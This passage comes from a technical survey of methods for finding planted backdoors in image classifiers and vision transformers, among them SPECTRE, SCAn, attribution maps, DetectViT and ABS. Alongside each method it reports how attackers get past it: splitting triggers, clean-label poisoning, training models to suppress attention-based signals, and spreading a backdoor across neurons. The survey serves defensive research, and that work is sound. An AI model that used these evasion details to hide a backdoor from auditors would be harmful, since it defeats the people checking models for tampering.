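Clean activations in real models vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose the clean variance is 9 along a direction unrelated to the trigger, such as lighting. This exceeds the variance of 2.71 along the trigger direction, so the top singular vector points along the lighting direction, where the poisoned images don't stand out.

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found in *SPECTRE* that this happened under most of the attacks they tested. With a one-pixel trigger and 125 poisoned images, the spectral signatures defence removed clean images instead of poisoned ones, and the attack success rate rose from 63% to 83% after retraining.

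SPECTRE first rescales the activations so that clean images vary equally in every direction, a step called whitening. In the example, the variance along the lighting direction falls from 9 to 1 and the variance along $D$ stays at 2.71, so $D$ becomes the top direction. The scale has to come from the clean images, because whitening with the covariance of the whole class would reduce both variances to 1 and hide the poison again.

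The auditor doesn't know which images are clean, so SPECTRE uses a robust estimator, which is designed to stay accurate when a small part of the data is corrupted. In a test with 250 poisoned images, the method removed none without whitening, 119 with ordinary whitening and 245 with robust whitening.

A further change deals with attackers who split the poison into groups, each with a different pixel as its trigger, and then use all the pixels together on the finished model. The poisoned images now differ from clean ones along several directions. SPECTRE's score therefore combines all directions, giving more weight to those with more variance left after whitening:

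$$s_i = \frac{h_i^\top Q\,h_i}{\mathrm{tr}(Q)}, \qquad Q = \exp\!\left(\frac{4(\tilde\Sigma - I)}{\|\tilde\Sigma\|_2-1}\right).$$

Here $h_i$ holds the whitened activations of image $i$, and $\tilde\Sigma$ is the covariance of all the $h_i$. The direction with the largest variance gets about 55 times ($e^4$) the weight of a direction with variance 1.

With two trigger pixels and 500 poisoned images, the attack success rate after retraining was 91% with spectral signatures, 90% with a simplified form of activation clustering and 0% with SPECTRE. In one test of Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack, SPECTRE found all 125 poisoned images, clustering found 17 and spectral signatures found one.

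SPECTRE still needs an estimate of how many images are poisoned. It also must reduce the number of dimensions before whitening, because 5,000 images per class are too few to estimate the covariance of 4,096 activations. No fixed number of dimensions worked for every attack, so Hayase and colleagues tried several and kept the one with the highest average score. Repeating this for every label also identified the target class in all their experiments where the attack succeeded more than a third of the time without a defense.

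### SCAn

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, planted class-specific triggers by adding "cover" images to the training data, which carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. The model then has to combine the trigger with the content of the source class, so the trigger no longer dominates the activations. The activations of poisoned images overlap with those of clean images in the target class, and k-means can't separate them.

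Their method, SCAn, uses information from the other classes. It treats an image's activations $r$ as the sum of an identity, which is the same for every image in class $t$, and a variation due to things like pose or lighting:

$$r = \mu_t + \varepsilon.$$

SCAn assumes that the variation follows the same distribution in every class, and it estimates this distribution from a small set of clean images. It then checks whether each class fits better as one group around a single centre or as two groups around separate centres. The improvement from using two is

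$$J_t = \sum_{r}\Big[d(r,\mu_t)^2 - d(r,\mu_{j(r)})^2\Big],$$

where $\mu_{j(r)}$ is the centre of the group that contains the image, and $d$ measures distance relative to the ordinary variation in each direction. Even a clean class fits two groups slightly better than one. SCAn therefore flags a class only if its $J_t$ is an outlier among all the classes, using the median absolute deviation as Neural Cleanse does, but with a threshold of about 7.4 instead of 2.

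Tang and colleagues compared activation clustering and SCAn on traffic signs, setting each method to catch 95% of the target classes. When the trigger was class-specific, activation clustering wrongly flagged 77.5% of clean classes, while SCAn flagged 0.15%. Neither method flagged any clean classes when the trigger worked on every class.

The main experiments on class-specific triggers set aside 10% of the data as clean images, but 0.3% was enough against a single trigger. With 1% set aside, SCAn began to miss target classes when the attacker planted eight or more triggers. The assumption about variation is plausible for faces and traffic signs, where the images in every class vary in similar ways.

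SCAn also fails on triggers that differ from image to image. *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (2023) suggests that such triggers change how the poisoned class varies. Beatrix, a later method, instead looks for images whose activations are correlated in ways unusual for their class.

### When poisoned and clean images do not separate

These methods all assume that poisoned and clean images with the same label separate in activation space. SPECTRE and SCAn can detect a smaller or better-hidden gap, but they still require one. The gap often exists, because a mislabelled image still resembles its original class and the trigger adds a strong signal. Clean-label poisoning removes the first difference, and there are theoretical arguments that poisoned data need not look unusual.

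If the activations of poisoned and clean images don't separate, a filter either flags nothing or removes clean images, and the backdoor survives retraining. For example, against the low-intensity clean-label attack in *Checkerboard* (2026), spectral signatures flagged 15% of the clean CIFAR-10 images and none of the poisoned ones.

In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) tested both 2018 filters on a white-square trigger in the corner of the image, with mixed results. On chest X-rays, activation clustering caught more than 99% of poisoned images at every poisoning rate. On CIFAR-10, both filters failed at the highest poisoning rate, even though the backdoor worked on 97% of triggered images. The AUROC below measures how well a method separates poisoned images from clean ones, rather than backdoored models from clean ones.

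| Poisoned share of CIFAR-10 training set | Poisoned share of target class | Spectral signatures, AUROC | Clustering, poisoned images caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 0.93 | 92% |
| 5% | 33% | 0.81 | 96% |
| 10% | 50% | 0.55 | 0% |

Tamang's version of clustering flags the smaller cluster only if it holds at most 35% of the class, which probably explains the zero. Tamang doesn't explain the spectral result, but the derivation above suggests a reason. When $e = 0.5$, clean images are centred at $-D/2$ and poisoned ones at $D/2$, so squaring the projections gives both groups the same typical score, however far apart they are. Few attackers would need that much poison, since the backdoor worked on 92% of triggered images at the 1% rate.

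Clean-label attacks are the more serious problem. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested four recent ones on CIFAR-10, each poisoning 10% of the target class. Narcissus optimises the trigger, while the other three, called Wicked, use a fixed trigger and carefully choose which images to poison. The table gives the ASR after filtering and retraining, with clean accuracy in the last row.

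| | No filter | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | FLARE | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91% | 4% | 12% | 5% | 13% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 90% | 89% | 90% | 7% | 27% |
| Wicked-Blended | 94% | 94% | 56% | 10% | 46% |
| Wicked-SIG | 94% | 94% | 76% | 7% | 34% |
| Clean accuracy | 95% | 90–95% | 90–94% | 46–55% | 93–95% |

Activation clustering had no effect on the three Wicked attacks, and SPECTRE helped only partly against two of them. *FLARE* (2024) combines activations from all hidden layers because the layer where poisoned images stand out differs between attacks. It stopped all four attacks here, but it removed so much clean data that the retrained model misclassified about half of the ordinary test images.

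Han and colleagues' method, SAGE, starts from a few images that an expert has already checked, by default 20 clean and two poisoned. It compares every training image with these, using a separate network trained on other data. SAGE gave the best balance of attack success rate and accuracy on the Wicked attacks, but in two of them a third to a half of triggered images still activated the backdoor. The method also requires someone to find the first two poisoned images.

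Tamang and Han and colleagues both used ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, so their numbers may not carry over to vision transformers. *DetectViT* (2026) describes a detector for transformers that uses attention weights, which control how much information each token takes from the others. The detector checks images given to a trained model, so it doesn't replace a filter for training data.

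### From suspicious images to the trigger

A list of suspicious images can consist mostly of clean ones. If an auditor using spectral signatures expects up to 250 poisoned images in a ten-class dataset, the method removes 375 images from every class, or 3,750 in total. If the estimate is right, at least 3,500 of those are clean. Identifying the target class first, as SPECTRE does, cuts the list to 375.

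The auditor must then extract the trigger from these images. Chen and colleagues did this by averaging all the images in a cluster. For the poisoned speed-limit cluster, the average showed a stop sign with a Post-it note. Averaging works when the trigger stays in one place while the rest of the image changes, but it would blur a trigger that moves or differs between images.

Looking at the images one by one may not help either. Han and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisoned images that had been subtly altered but kept their original labels.

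## Locating the trigger in an image with attribution maps and attention

Sometimes an auditor has only one suspicious image and no training set, for example a photo of a stop sign that a deployed model labelled "speed limit". If the image carries a trigger, the auditor only needs to find the part of the image that caused the label, rather than reconstruct a trigger by optimisation. An attribution map scores how much each region of an image contributed to a prediction. Grad-CAM and integrated gradients are common ways to compute one.

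### From a map to a candidate trigger

Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the activation of channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$ in a late convolutional layer with $Z$ positions, and let $f_c$ be the model's score for class $c$. Grad-CAM gives each channel a weight, which is the average effect of its activations on that score, and adds up the weighted channels:

$$w_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad M^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k^c A^k\Big).$$

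ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the map shows only regions that raise the score. Suppose one channel responds to a yellow square with an activation of 5 and has a weight of 0.8 for "speed limit". The map then has a value of 4 at the square. A second channel responds to the outline of the stop sign with an activation of 6 and a weight of −0.5. This gives −3, which ReLU turns into 0, so only the square is bright. The map is coarse. In a standard ResNet, the last convolutional layer has 7 by 7 positions for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, and Grad-CAM stretches this grid over the whole image.

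Integrated gradients scores individual pixels. It starts from a baseline image $x'$, usually all black, and fades in the real image $x$ while adding up the gradients along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The scores of all pixels sum to $f_c(x)-f_c(x')$. The gradient at the finished image is often a poor guide to a pixel's effect. Suppose a one-pixel trigger raises $f_c$ by 10 as its brightness goes from 0 to 0.2, and further brightening has no effect. The gradient is zero at full brightness, but along the path it is 50 for the first fifth and zero afterwards, which averages to 10, the trigger's full effect.

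The auditor still has to turn the map into a region. They can draw a box around the highest value, keep the top few percent of pixels, or divide the pixels into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group. Each rule returns a region even for a clean image, where it is usually part of the object. Researchers have separately tested whether people can identify a trigger by looking at such maps.

### Pasting the region onto other images

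According to *Xplain* (Kumari, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2024), SentiNet uses Grad-CAM to find a connected region of an image, then tests whether that region works as a trigger by placing it on other images. If the misclassification persists, SentiNet rejects the original image. A related defence, Februus, instead covers the region with a neutral colour so that the model can classify the rest of the image.

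Pasting is an intervention on the input, because the auditor changes an image and observes the new label. Computing a map uses gradients to estimate which pixels mattered in one image, without changing the image or the model.

Pasting a region onto clean images needs a control, because a patch can change a label just by covering the object. If a region from the stop sign changes the label of 92 of 100 clean images to "speed limit", and a grey patch of the same size and position does so for only three, the region's content is responsible. The region could still be a natural trigger rather than a planted one, since a dog's face cut from an ordinary photograph might change many labels to "dog". An auditor who pastes the region in only one new place could also miss a trigger that depends on position. Kumari and colleagues give an example of a trigger that changes "tree" to "forest" in the top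 right corner but has no effect in the bottom right.

### Transformers and convolutional networks

Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*, measured how often the brightest part of a map covers the trigger. They used a clean-label attack in which the trigger never appears in the training data. Each poisoned image looks like the target class, but its features are close to those of a triggered image from another class. They added 600 such images to ImageNet and retrained only the last layer of each model. They then pasted the trigger, a square of 30 by 30 pixels, onto test images.

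For convolutional networks, they used Grad-CAM and similar methods. For models with attention, they used GradRollout, which multiplies the attention weights by the gradients of the predicted class's score and averages over the attention heads. They then put a black square of the trigger's size over the point in the image where the map was highest and classified the image again.

| Model | Type | IoU with trigger | ASR before and after blocking | Clean accuracy before and after |
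|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Convolutional | 0.19 | 55% → 49% | 72% → 59% |
| ResNet-18 | Convolutional | 0.07 | 42% → 43% | 67% → 55% |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 0.04 | 35% → 37% | 74% → 64% |
| PatchConv | Convolutional with attention | 0.27 | 38% → 14% | 80% → 76% |
| ViT-Base | Transformer | 0.47 | 61% → 16% | 79% → 77% |
| CaiT | Transformer | 0.66 | 84% → 31% | 85% → 74% |

Blocking also restored correct labels in ViT-Base, which classified 21% of triggered images correctly before blocking and 66% afterwards, compared with 77% of clean images from the same classes. In ResNet-50, the black square often made results worse. When the attack aimed to have mountain bikes labeled as iPods, blocking raised its success rate from 42% to 62%, which is consistent with the square hiding the bike and leaving the trigger visible.

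The researchers knew the trigger's size and made the black square match it. When they varied the square's width from 10 to 70 pixels, the attack success rate (ASR) was lowest at 30 pixels and was below the undefended rate at almost every size.

Subramanya and colleagues attribute the difference to architecture because three attribution map methods all failed on ResNet-18. That conclusion is probably too strong, since they never compared the two kinds of model with the same map method. They also group PatchConv with the transformers, but it is a convolutional network that uses attention to combine its features. Its result suggests that the attention weights, rather than the absence of convolutions, make the trigger easier to find. Grad-CAM has also located triggers in convolutional networks under a different attack.

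### Recovering a trigger from one misclassified image

That result comes from Liu, Reiter and Gong (2024), in *Mudjacking*, who repair foundation models, large models that turn an image into a vector of features for other people's classifiers. A customer notices a mistake and sends the provider the misclassified image $x_b$ and a correctly classified image $x_r$ of the same class. The provider has no access to the customer's classifier, so there is no class score to explain. Mudjacking instead explains how far apart the two feature vectors are:

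$$\ell = 1-\cos\big(h(x_b),h(x_r)\big),$$

where $h$ is the foundation model. If both images show a truck but one contains a trigger, the trigger should account for most of the distance.

By default, Mudjacking measures each region's contribution by occlusion, covering one rectangle at a time and recording how much $\ell$ changes. Unlike a gradient map, the resulting map comes from intervening on the input. Mudjacking then uses k-means to split the pixels into two groups by score and takes the higher-scoring group as the candidate trigger.

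The provider pastes the candidate trigger onto clean images and retrains the foundation model until the features are about the same with and without it. In the main experiment, the real trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner. Liu and colleagues compared four attribution methods by how well this retraining worked against the real trigger.

| Attribution method | ASR after repair | Accuracy on triggered images |
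|---|---|---|
| No repair | 99.8% | 0.1% |
| Occlusion | 2.4% | 73.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 3.4% | 71.4% |
| Saliency map (plain gradients) | 11.9% | 61.7% |
| Guided backpropagation | 13.6% | 61.7% |

Clean accuracy stayed at about 76% throughout. Occlusion and Grad-CAM recovered most of the white square, while the other two methods recovered only part of it. Repair without any recovered trigger left the attack success rate at 26%, so even a partial trigger helped. These numbers measure how well the repair worked, and the paper doesn't report the overlap (IoU) between the recovered and true triggers.

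A trigger made of two squares in opposite corners was also recoverable, and repair reduced the ASR to 3.8%. When the attacker placed the trigger at random positions, the standard repair left the ASR at 41% because it always pasted the candidate trigger in the same place. Pasting it at random positions cut the ASR to 3.5%. Dynamic triggers, which vary from image to image, were harder to remove, and a repair based on one image reduced their ASR only from 97% to 38%.

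Mudjacking doesn't check whether the image has a trigger. K-means always returns a higher-scoring group, so an ordinary mistake by the model also yields a "trigger". Repairing the model with such a false trigger did little damage, but an auditor who wants to know whether the model is backdoored would still need to test the region by pasting it onto other images.

### Scoring the maps with planted triggers

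For most images, nobody knows which pixels determined the model's output, so it is hard to tell an accurate attribution map from one that only looks plausible. Backdoors help because the researcher chooses the trigger and knows where it is. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) presents BackX, a benchmark built on this idea.

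BackX computes a map for a triggered image $\tilde x$ and selects the $k$% of pixels with the highest scores. It then replaces these with the corresponding pixels from the clean image $x$:

$$\hat x = \tilde x\odot(1-S)+x\odot S,$$

where $S$ is 1 for selected pixels and 0 elsewhere. A good map selects the trigger, so that a small replacement restores the clean image. Activation patching does the same with activations instead of pixels. Using clean pixels avoids a problem with black squares, which create images unlike anything in the training data and may change the prediction for that reason alone.

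The benchmark reports the ASR on the repaired images and the trigger recall, which is the share of the trigger's pixels that the selection includes. If the selection is exactly as large as the trigger, a recall of 0.5 corresponds to an IoU of 0.33. BackX also measures how far the logits return to their clean values. If the target class has a logit of 2 on the clean image, 12 on the triggered one and 4 after the replacement, the trigger's effect on that logit has fallen by 80%. If the true class's logit goes from 10 to 3 and back to 8, it has recovered 71% of what it lost. The true-class recovery is lower for maps that select pixels important to the target class without restoring the right answer. All nine methods in the benchmark were better at lowering the target class than at restoring the true one.

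Yang and colleagues tested ResNets on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and ImageNet, using blended triggers confined to part of the image and SSBA's faint patterns, which vary from image to image. Methods that score each pixel generally located the blended triggers better than Grad-CAM did. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image, was among the best. Integrated gradients and its variants gave more stable results across datasets. Combining Grad-CAM with pixel-level gradients improved its results on all three datasets.

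The same method can also give different maps depending on its settings. Ignoring the sign of each score made plain gradients better at locating triggers. Grad-CAM located triggers better when used to explain the class's probability, while the pixel-level methods did better with the logit. An auditor who uses default settings may therefore get a worse map than the method can produce.

Yang and colleagues found that making the blended trigger more visible did not improve recall, and in their example maps the more visible triggers were sometimes harder to find. They suggest that a model learns a clear trigger easily, so its weights need less fine-tuning to fit it, but they didn't test this explanation. Saturation could have the same effect, because if half of a strong trigger is enough to bring the model's confidence close to its maximum, the gradients for the other half are small. Varying the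 share of poisoned training images from 0.1% to 10% also made little difference.

### Baselines, saturation and decoys

Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's score by its difference from the baseline, $x_i-x'_i$, so a pixel that matches the baseline always scores zero. A black trigger is therefore invisible in a map with a black baseline, as is a white trigger with a white baseline. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger's colour should try several baselines.

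Saturation can also produce bright specks in irrelevant places. In the earlier example, the trigger reached its full effect after a fifth of the path, so only ten of 50 steps carry information. The other 40 fall on the flat part, where a real network's gradients are small but noisy, and this noise can add up. One variant, Left-IG, addresses this by using only the first part of the path, where the output still changes substantially.

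Kumari and colleagues designed Xplain to solve both problems by adding noise and a second copy of the baseline to the images along the path. With a black baseline, their formula evaluates the gradients at

$$\alpha^2(2+\varepsilon)\,x \quad\text{instead of}\quad \alpha x,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise. The noise is meant to keep the output changing, so that the gradients don't vanish. They describe the result as independent of the baseline, but the formula keeps the factor $x_i-x'_i$, and a black pixel still scores zero. The path also ends at an image about twice as bright as the real one, so the scores no longer sum to the difference in output between the real image and the baseline.

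On ordinary ImageNet pictures, Xplain scored better than integrated gradients and three variants in all 12 comparisons, which tested how quickly revealing or deleting the highest-scoring pixels changed the prediction. The evidence on triggers is weaker, because Kumari and colleagues compared example images and gave no localisation score.

Their decoy experiments reveal a general weakness in attribution maps. They trained a model on images with a harmless patch, the decoy, and correct labels, and on other images with both the decoy and a real trigger. The decoy alone caused the model to give 0.02% of images the target label, while the real trigger did so for 98%. On images with both, the four older methods gave the decoy too much importance. Pasting the decoy onto other images would expose it, since it doesn't change their labels.

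In a second model, either of two patches alone activated the backdoor on at most 3.4% of images, but both together activated it on 99%. Auditors who pasted one patch at a time would wrongly rule out both, so they have to paste all the bright regions together before ruling any of them out.

### How a trigger changes agreement between attention heads

*DetectViT* uses attention weights to detect whether an image contains a trigger. An attention layer in a vision transformer has several heads, each with its own weights. For the [CLS] token, which gathers information for the prediction, a head's weights form a distribution over the image patches.

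On clean images, the heads concentrate on different places, and they do so to a similar degree. A small, prominent trigger draws almost all heads to the same spot. A faint trigger over the whole image affects them unequally: some heads spread their weight across nearly all image patches, while others concentrate on the few where the trigger stands out most. The method has a score for each pattern. Let $a^{l,h}$ be the distribution for head $h$ in layer $l$, scaled to sum to 1. The consistency score is the average cosine similarity between pairs of heads, in the layer where it is highest:

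$$S_{\text{cons}}=\max_l\ \underset{h<h'}{\mathrm{mean}}\ \cos\big(a^{l,h},a^{l,h'}\big).$$

The other score uses entropy, which is low when a head concentrates on a few image patches and high when it spreads its weight evenly. It measures how much entropy varies between heads:

$$S_{\text{var}}=\max_l\ \mathrm{Var}_h\Big(-\sum_i a_i^{l,h}\log a_i^{l,h}\Big).$$

With two heads and four image patches, the attention weights on a clean image might be (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7). Their similarity is 0.31, and the variance is zero because both heads are equally concentrated. If a patch trigger in the last position changes the first head's weights to (0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.85), the similarity rises to 0.99. If a blended trigger produces (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) and (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), the similarity is only 0.52, but the variance rises to 0.37.

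The auditor computes both scores for 128 clean images from any source and sets each threshold at the mean plus three standard deviations. The method flags an image if either score exceeds its threshold. It needs no training data or labels, and checking an image takes about 0.01 to 0.02 seconds.

The table shows the share of triggered images that each score caught in the four main tests. BadCLIP here is a patch attack, unrelated to the faint-noise attack of the same name that CLIP-Inspector targets.

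| Attack | Trigger | Consistency alone | Entropy variance alone | Either score | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | One optimised patch | 100% | 80% | 100% | 1.6% |
| TrojViT | Several optimised patches | 90% | 44% | 91% | 5.9% |
| BadCLIP | One optimised patch | 100% | 90% | 100% | 0.2% |
| BadVision | Faint pattern over the whole image | 0% | 96% | 96% | 3.0% |

DetectViT caught 93% to 99% of triggered images across five further attacks and flagged 0.6% to 7.1% of clean ones. These attacks included a clean-label attack, a trigger built from low image frequencies and another optimised whole-image pattern. A trigger's visible form doesn't always predict which score will catch it. For example, DRUPE uses a patch, but its training makes triggered images resemble clean ones internally. This lowers the consistency score and raises the variance, and the variance accounts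 for nearly all detections. The tests did not include warping or colour quantisation.

If clean scores followed a normal distribution and the calibration pictures resembled the test images, the two thresholds together would flag at most about 0.3% of clean images. The actual rates were mostly higher and depended on the calibration pictures. With 64 pictures of food, the method flagged 20% of clean images in the TrojViT test. Even the 5.9% in the table is high when triggers are rare. In that test, the method flagged about 454 of the 500 triggered images and 564 of the 9,500 clean ones, so more than half of the flagged images were clean.

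*DetectViT* also tested attackers who train the model to keep these scores low. Suppressing the consistency score alone did not help BadViT or BadCLIP evade detection, because the variance rose instead. Suppressing both cut BadCLIP's ASR to 15% and halved BadViT's clean accuracy to 41%. When BadVision was trained to suppress the variance, the method caught no triggered images, the attack still worked on 35% of them, and the model's captions for clean images were about as good as before. This result doesn't fully support the paper's conclusion that an attacker can't remove the signals without destroying the attack.

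A flagged image also doesn't prove that the model is backdoored. TrojViT leaves the image-processing part of the model unchanged and plants its backdoor in the classification head, yet its optimised patches still attract attention. An adversarial patch could also attract attention in a clean model. The auditor can look for the trigger in the image patches that the attention heads agree on, but the paper does not measure how accurately this locates it.

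### Triggers and tasks that a map cannot localise

A whole-image trigger may leave nothing useful to cut out. A region cut from a WaNet image contains part of the original picture, so pasting it elsewhere transfers that content instead of the warp. Input-aware triggers also evade the pasting test, because the model learns to ignore a pattern made for a different picture. An auditor who relies on SentiNet's steps would clear both kinds of image.

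Attribution maps can still identify pixels that disable a faint trigger when replaced. In BackX, pixel-level methods did this well for SSBA on small images. But on ImageNet, replacing randomly chosen pixels also disabled the trigger, so Yang and colleagues left that test out. When random pixels work as well, disabling the trigger is weak evidence that a map has located it.

Grad-CAM and integrated gradients explain one score at a time, but an object detector produces scores for many boxes, so the auditor has to choose which box to explain. If the trigger makes the detector miss an object, the output contains no box for that object. Some models that answer questions about images first run a separate object detector and use only the features of its boxes. Reese and colleagues report that this separation forced TIJO, a trigger-inversion method for such models, to search among box features instead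 of pixels. The separation also interrupts the gradients that an attribution map needs, so an auditor can trace the answer back to a box but not to the pixels inside it.

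## Changing neuron activations to find the backdoor

Intervening on activations can reveal which parts of the model turn the trigger into the target label, whereas an attribution map only shows which part of an image mattered. The procedure is the same for a neuron, a channel or an attention head. The auditor chooses a component, sets its activation to a new value, decides which other activations may change in response, and records the change in the target class's logit.

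McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, describe such experiments in notation borrowed from causal inference. Let $z_t(x)$ be the logit of class $t$ on image $x$, $A$ the chosen component and $a'$ its new value. The effect is

$$\Delta_t = z_t\big(x \mid \mathrm{do}(A=a')\big) - z_t(x),$$

where "do" means that the component takes the value $a'$ whatever the earlier layers computed. Suppose the target logit is 15 on a triggered image and 3 on the same image without the trigger. If setting one channel to zero lowers the logit from 15 to 6, the effect is −9, or three quarters of the 12 points that the trigger added. McGrath and colleagues worked on a language model, where $t$ is a word instead of a class. They also subtract the average of all logits first, because a change that raises every logit equally doesn't alter the prediction.

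In most experiments the later layers recompute their activations from the changed value, which gives the total effect. The auditor can also hold the later components at their original values, so that the change reaches the output only through the residual stream. This gives the direct effect, which can differ a lot from the total effect.

### Ablation and patching

Zero ablation, the simplest choice, sets a channel to 0. If the channel never falls below 3 on ordinary images, this gives the later layers an input unlike any they received in training. Mean ablation uses the channel's average over clean images, which can be just as unrealistic. For example, a channel that is 0 on half the images and 10 on the other half averages 5, a value that no image produces. Resampled ablation takes the value from another randomly chosen input. McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative inputs each time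 and found that single replacements gave very different results, so the effect has to be averaged over many.

Activation patching uses a deliberately chosen input, ideally the same picture with the trigger added or removed. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves that, in a simplified network whose components add up to the output, patching measures how much a component differs between two inputs, while ablation measures its absolute level on one of them. Suppose a neuron with an output weight of 1 has an activation of 10 on the triggered image and 9 on the clean one. Patching in the clean value lowers the logit by 1, while zero ablation lowers it by 10, even though the neuron hardly responds to the trigger.

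The direction of the patch also matters. Copying a clean activation into the triggered image tests whether the backdoor needs the trigger's effect on that component, while copying a triggered activation into the clean image tests whether that effect is enough to set off the backdoor. A component can pass only one of these tests. Suppose the target logit is $2(a_1+a_2)$, the strongest rival logit is 10, and the trigger raises both activations from 0 to 8. Copying either triggered activation into the clean image gives a target logit of 16, so each neuron is sufficient. Restoring either neuron to 0 in the triggered image also gives 16, so neither is necessary. An auditor who only removed neurons one at a time would therefore fail to identify either neuron as part of the backdoor.

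Patching an entire layer always restores the clean output, because the later layers then receive exactly what they would have received from the clean image. A successful patch therefore helps to locate the backdoor only if it covers a small part of the layer.

### Artificial Brain Stimulation

Patching in its ideal form requires a triggered image, which an auditor of a finished model rarely has. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) avoid the need for one in *ABS* (Artificial Brain Stimulation) by raising and lowering neuron activations directly. They assume that the trigger works on images of every class and that at least one neuron can raise the target class's logit on its own. Their method needs the model and one clean image per class.

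ABS runs the model on a clean image, then varies one neuron's activation while keeping the other neurons in the same layer at their observed values. This produces a curve of the logit against the activation for each class. In ReLU networks, the curve consists of straight segments and can be computed exactly, but that takes hours on a large model, so ABS samples points instead. It adds points wherever three neighbouring samples don't lie on a line. It also staggers the sample positions between classes, so that a sharp peak missed on one class's curve may still show up as a bend in another's.

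To score a neuron for a class, ABS measures how far the class's logit rises from its original value to the curve's peak. It takes the smallest rise over all images from other classes, because a backdoor should work on all of them. It then subtracts the smallest rise of the second-highest class. Suppose a neuron raises "airplane" by 30, 25 and 28 on three images and "ship" by 20, 4 and 18. The smallest rises are 25 and 4, so the neuron scores 21 for "airplane". A neuron for an ordinary feature that airplanes and ships share would raise both classes and score close to zero.

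A high score is still weak evidence, because there may be no image that drives the neuron to the peak. ABS therefore takes the ten best candidates and tries to reconstruct a trigger for each. For candidate neuron $n$ it minimises

$$L = w_1\sum_{j\neq n}\big|a_j(x')-a_j(x)\big| \;-\; w_2\,a_n(x') \;+\; w_3\,|m|,$$

where $x'$ is the clean image $x$ with the pattern added, $|m|$ is the mask size and the sum covers the other neurons in the layer. The search looks for a small pattern that activates one neuron strongly and leaves its neighbours alone. In one backdoored digit classifier, a benign neuron and a compromised one had similar curves. But no image, with or without the trigger, raised the benign neuron above 1.8, too low to have any effect, while triggered images drove the compromised neuron to 10.4.

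In the final step, ABS pastes the reconstructed pattern onto clean images held back from the search and measures how many of their predicted labels change to the target class. For triggers that change the whole image, such as Instagram filters, ABS reconstructs a simple pixel transformation instead of a patch.

### How well ABS worked

Liu and colleagues tested 177 backdoored models and 144 clean ones. On backdoored models, the reconstructed triggers usually worked on 90% to 100% of images, with a low of 77% for an object detector. On clean models, the best pattern worked on 5% to 80%, depending on the dataset and architecture. The highest rates came from CIFAR-10, where some patterns looked like antlers and made the models classify most pictures as "deer".

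The paper compares ABS with Neural Cleanse on models trained on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. Among models with patch-like or faint triggers, Neural Cleanse identified the target class in 0% to 33% when it had one image per class and in 60% to 100% when it had the full training set, depending on the dataset and architecture. The corresponding figures for ABS were 98% to 100%, but these are average success rates of reconstructed triggers rather than shares of models, so the size of the gap is less certain than it looks. Most triggers also covered about 6% of the image, a size at which Neural Cleanse was already failing on many models.

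ABS can also work poorly when the trigger is larger than the mask the auditor allows. When the auditor capped the mask at 6% of the image and the real trigger covered 14%, the reconstructed pattern worked on only 33% of images. Raising the cap to 14% increased this to 85%. A larger cap therefore helps ABS find backdoors, but it also makes natural triggers easier to find.

Liu and colleagues also scanned 30 age and gender classifiers from a public collection. One pattern made an age model assign 88% of test pictures to the group aged 25 to 32, a far higher share than for most of the other age models. Nobody knew whether an attacker had tampered with that model.

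*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* later re-tested ABS, with less favourable results. It used a small, fixed patch that worked on every class, as ABS assumes. ABS missed the backdoor when 11% of the training data was poisoned, although the attack succeeded almost every time. ABS also failed when the attacker allowed only small changes to the weights. According to the paper, the assumption that one or a few neurons carry the backdoor rarely holds.

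### A backdoor that needs two neurons

A small example shows how stimulating single neurons can fail. Let the target logit be

$$z_t = 8\max(0,\;a_1+a_2-6),$$

let the rival logit be 10, and suppose 5 is the highest activation the auditor tests. Both neurons are at 0 on clean images. Raising either one to 5 gives $8\max(0,-1)=0$, so its curve is flat and ABS has no reason to shortlist it. If the trigger raises both to 5, the target logit is $8\times 4=32$ and the model returns the attacker's label.

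Here each neuron is necessary and neither is sufficient, the reverse of the earlier example. With a triggered image, the auditor could find both neurons by ablating them one at a time, since removing either lowers the target logit to 0. With only clean images, they could test higher activations. Raising a single neuron above 7.25 makes the model predict the target class, but if no image can drive it that high, the trigger search will reject that neuron as a false alarm.

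Stimulating pairs of neurons would solve this example, but a layer with 10,000 neurons has about 50 million pairs, and a backdoor could need three or more neurons. Liu and colleagues tried reconstructing triggers from several neurons at once, and the patterns looked no better than those from one. But each of these neurons had already raised the target class's score on its own, so the test doesn't apply to backdoors that only work through a combination.

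An attacker can spread the backdoor over many neurons. Liu and colleagues trained models with three kinds of penalty meant to do this, including one that keeps activations similar on clean and triggered images. ABS still detected the backdoors, but it had to reconstruct triggers for 40 candidate neurons instead of 10.

### Ex-Ray and natural triggers

Even a correctly reconstructed trigger may be a natural feature of the data rather than a planted backdoor. In one set of models from the TrojAI programme, ABS flagged 218 of 552 clean models, often because two traffic signs differed only in a small central symbol. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) uses activation swaps to recognise such cases.

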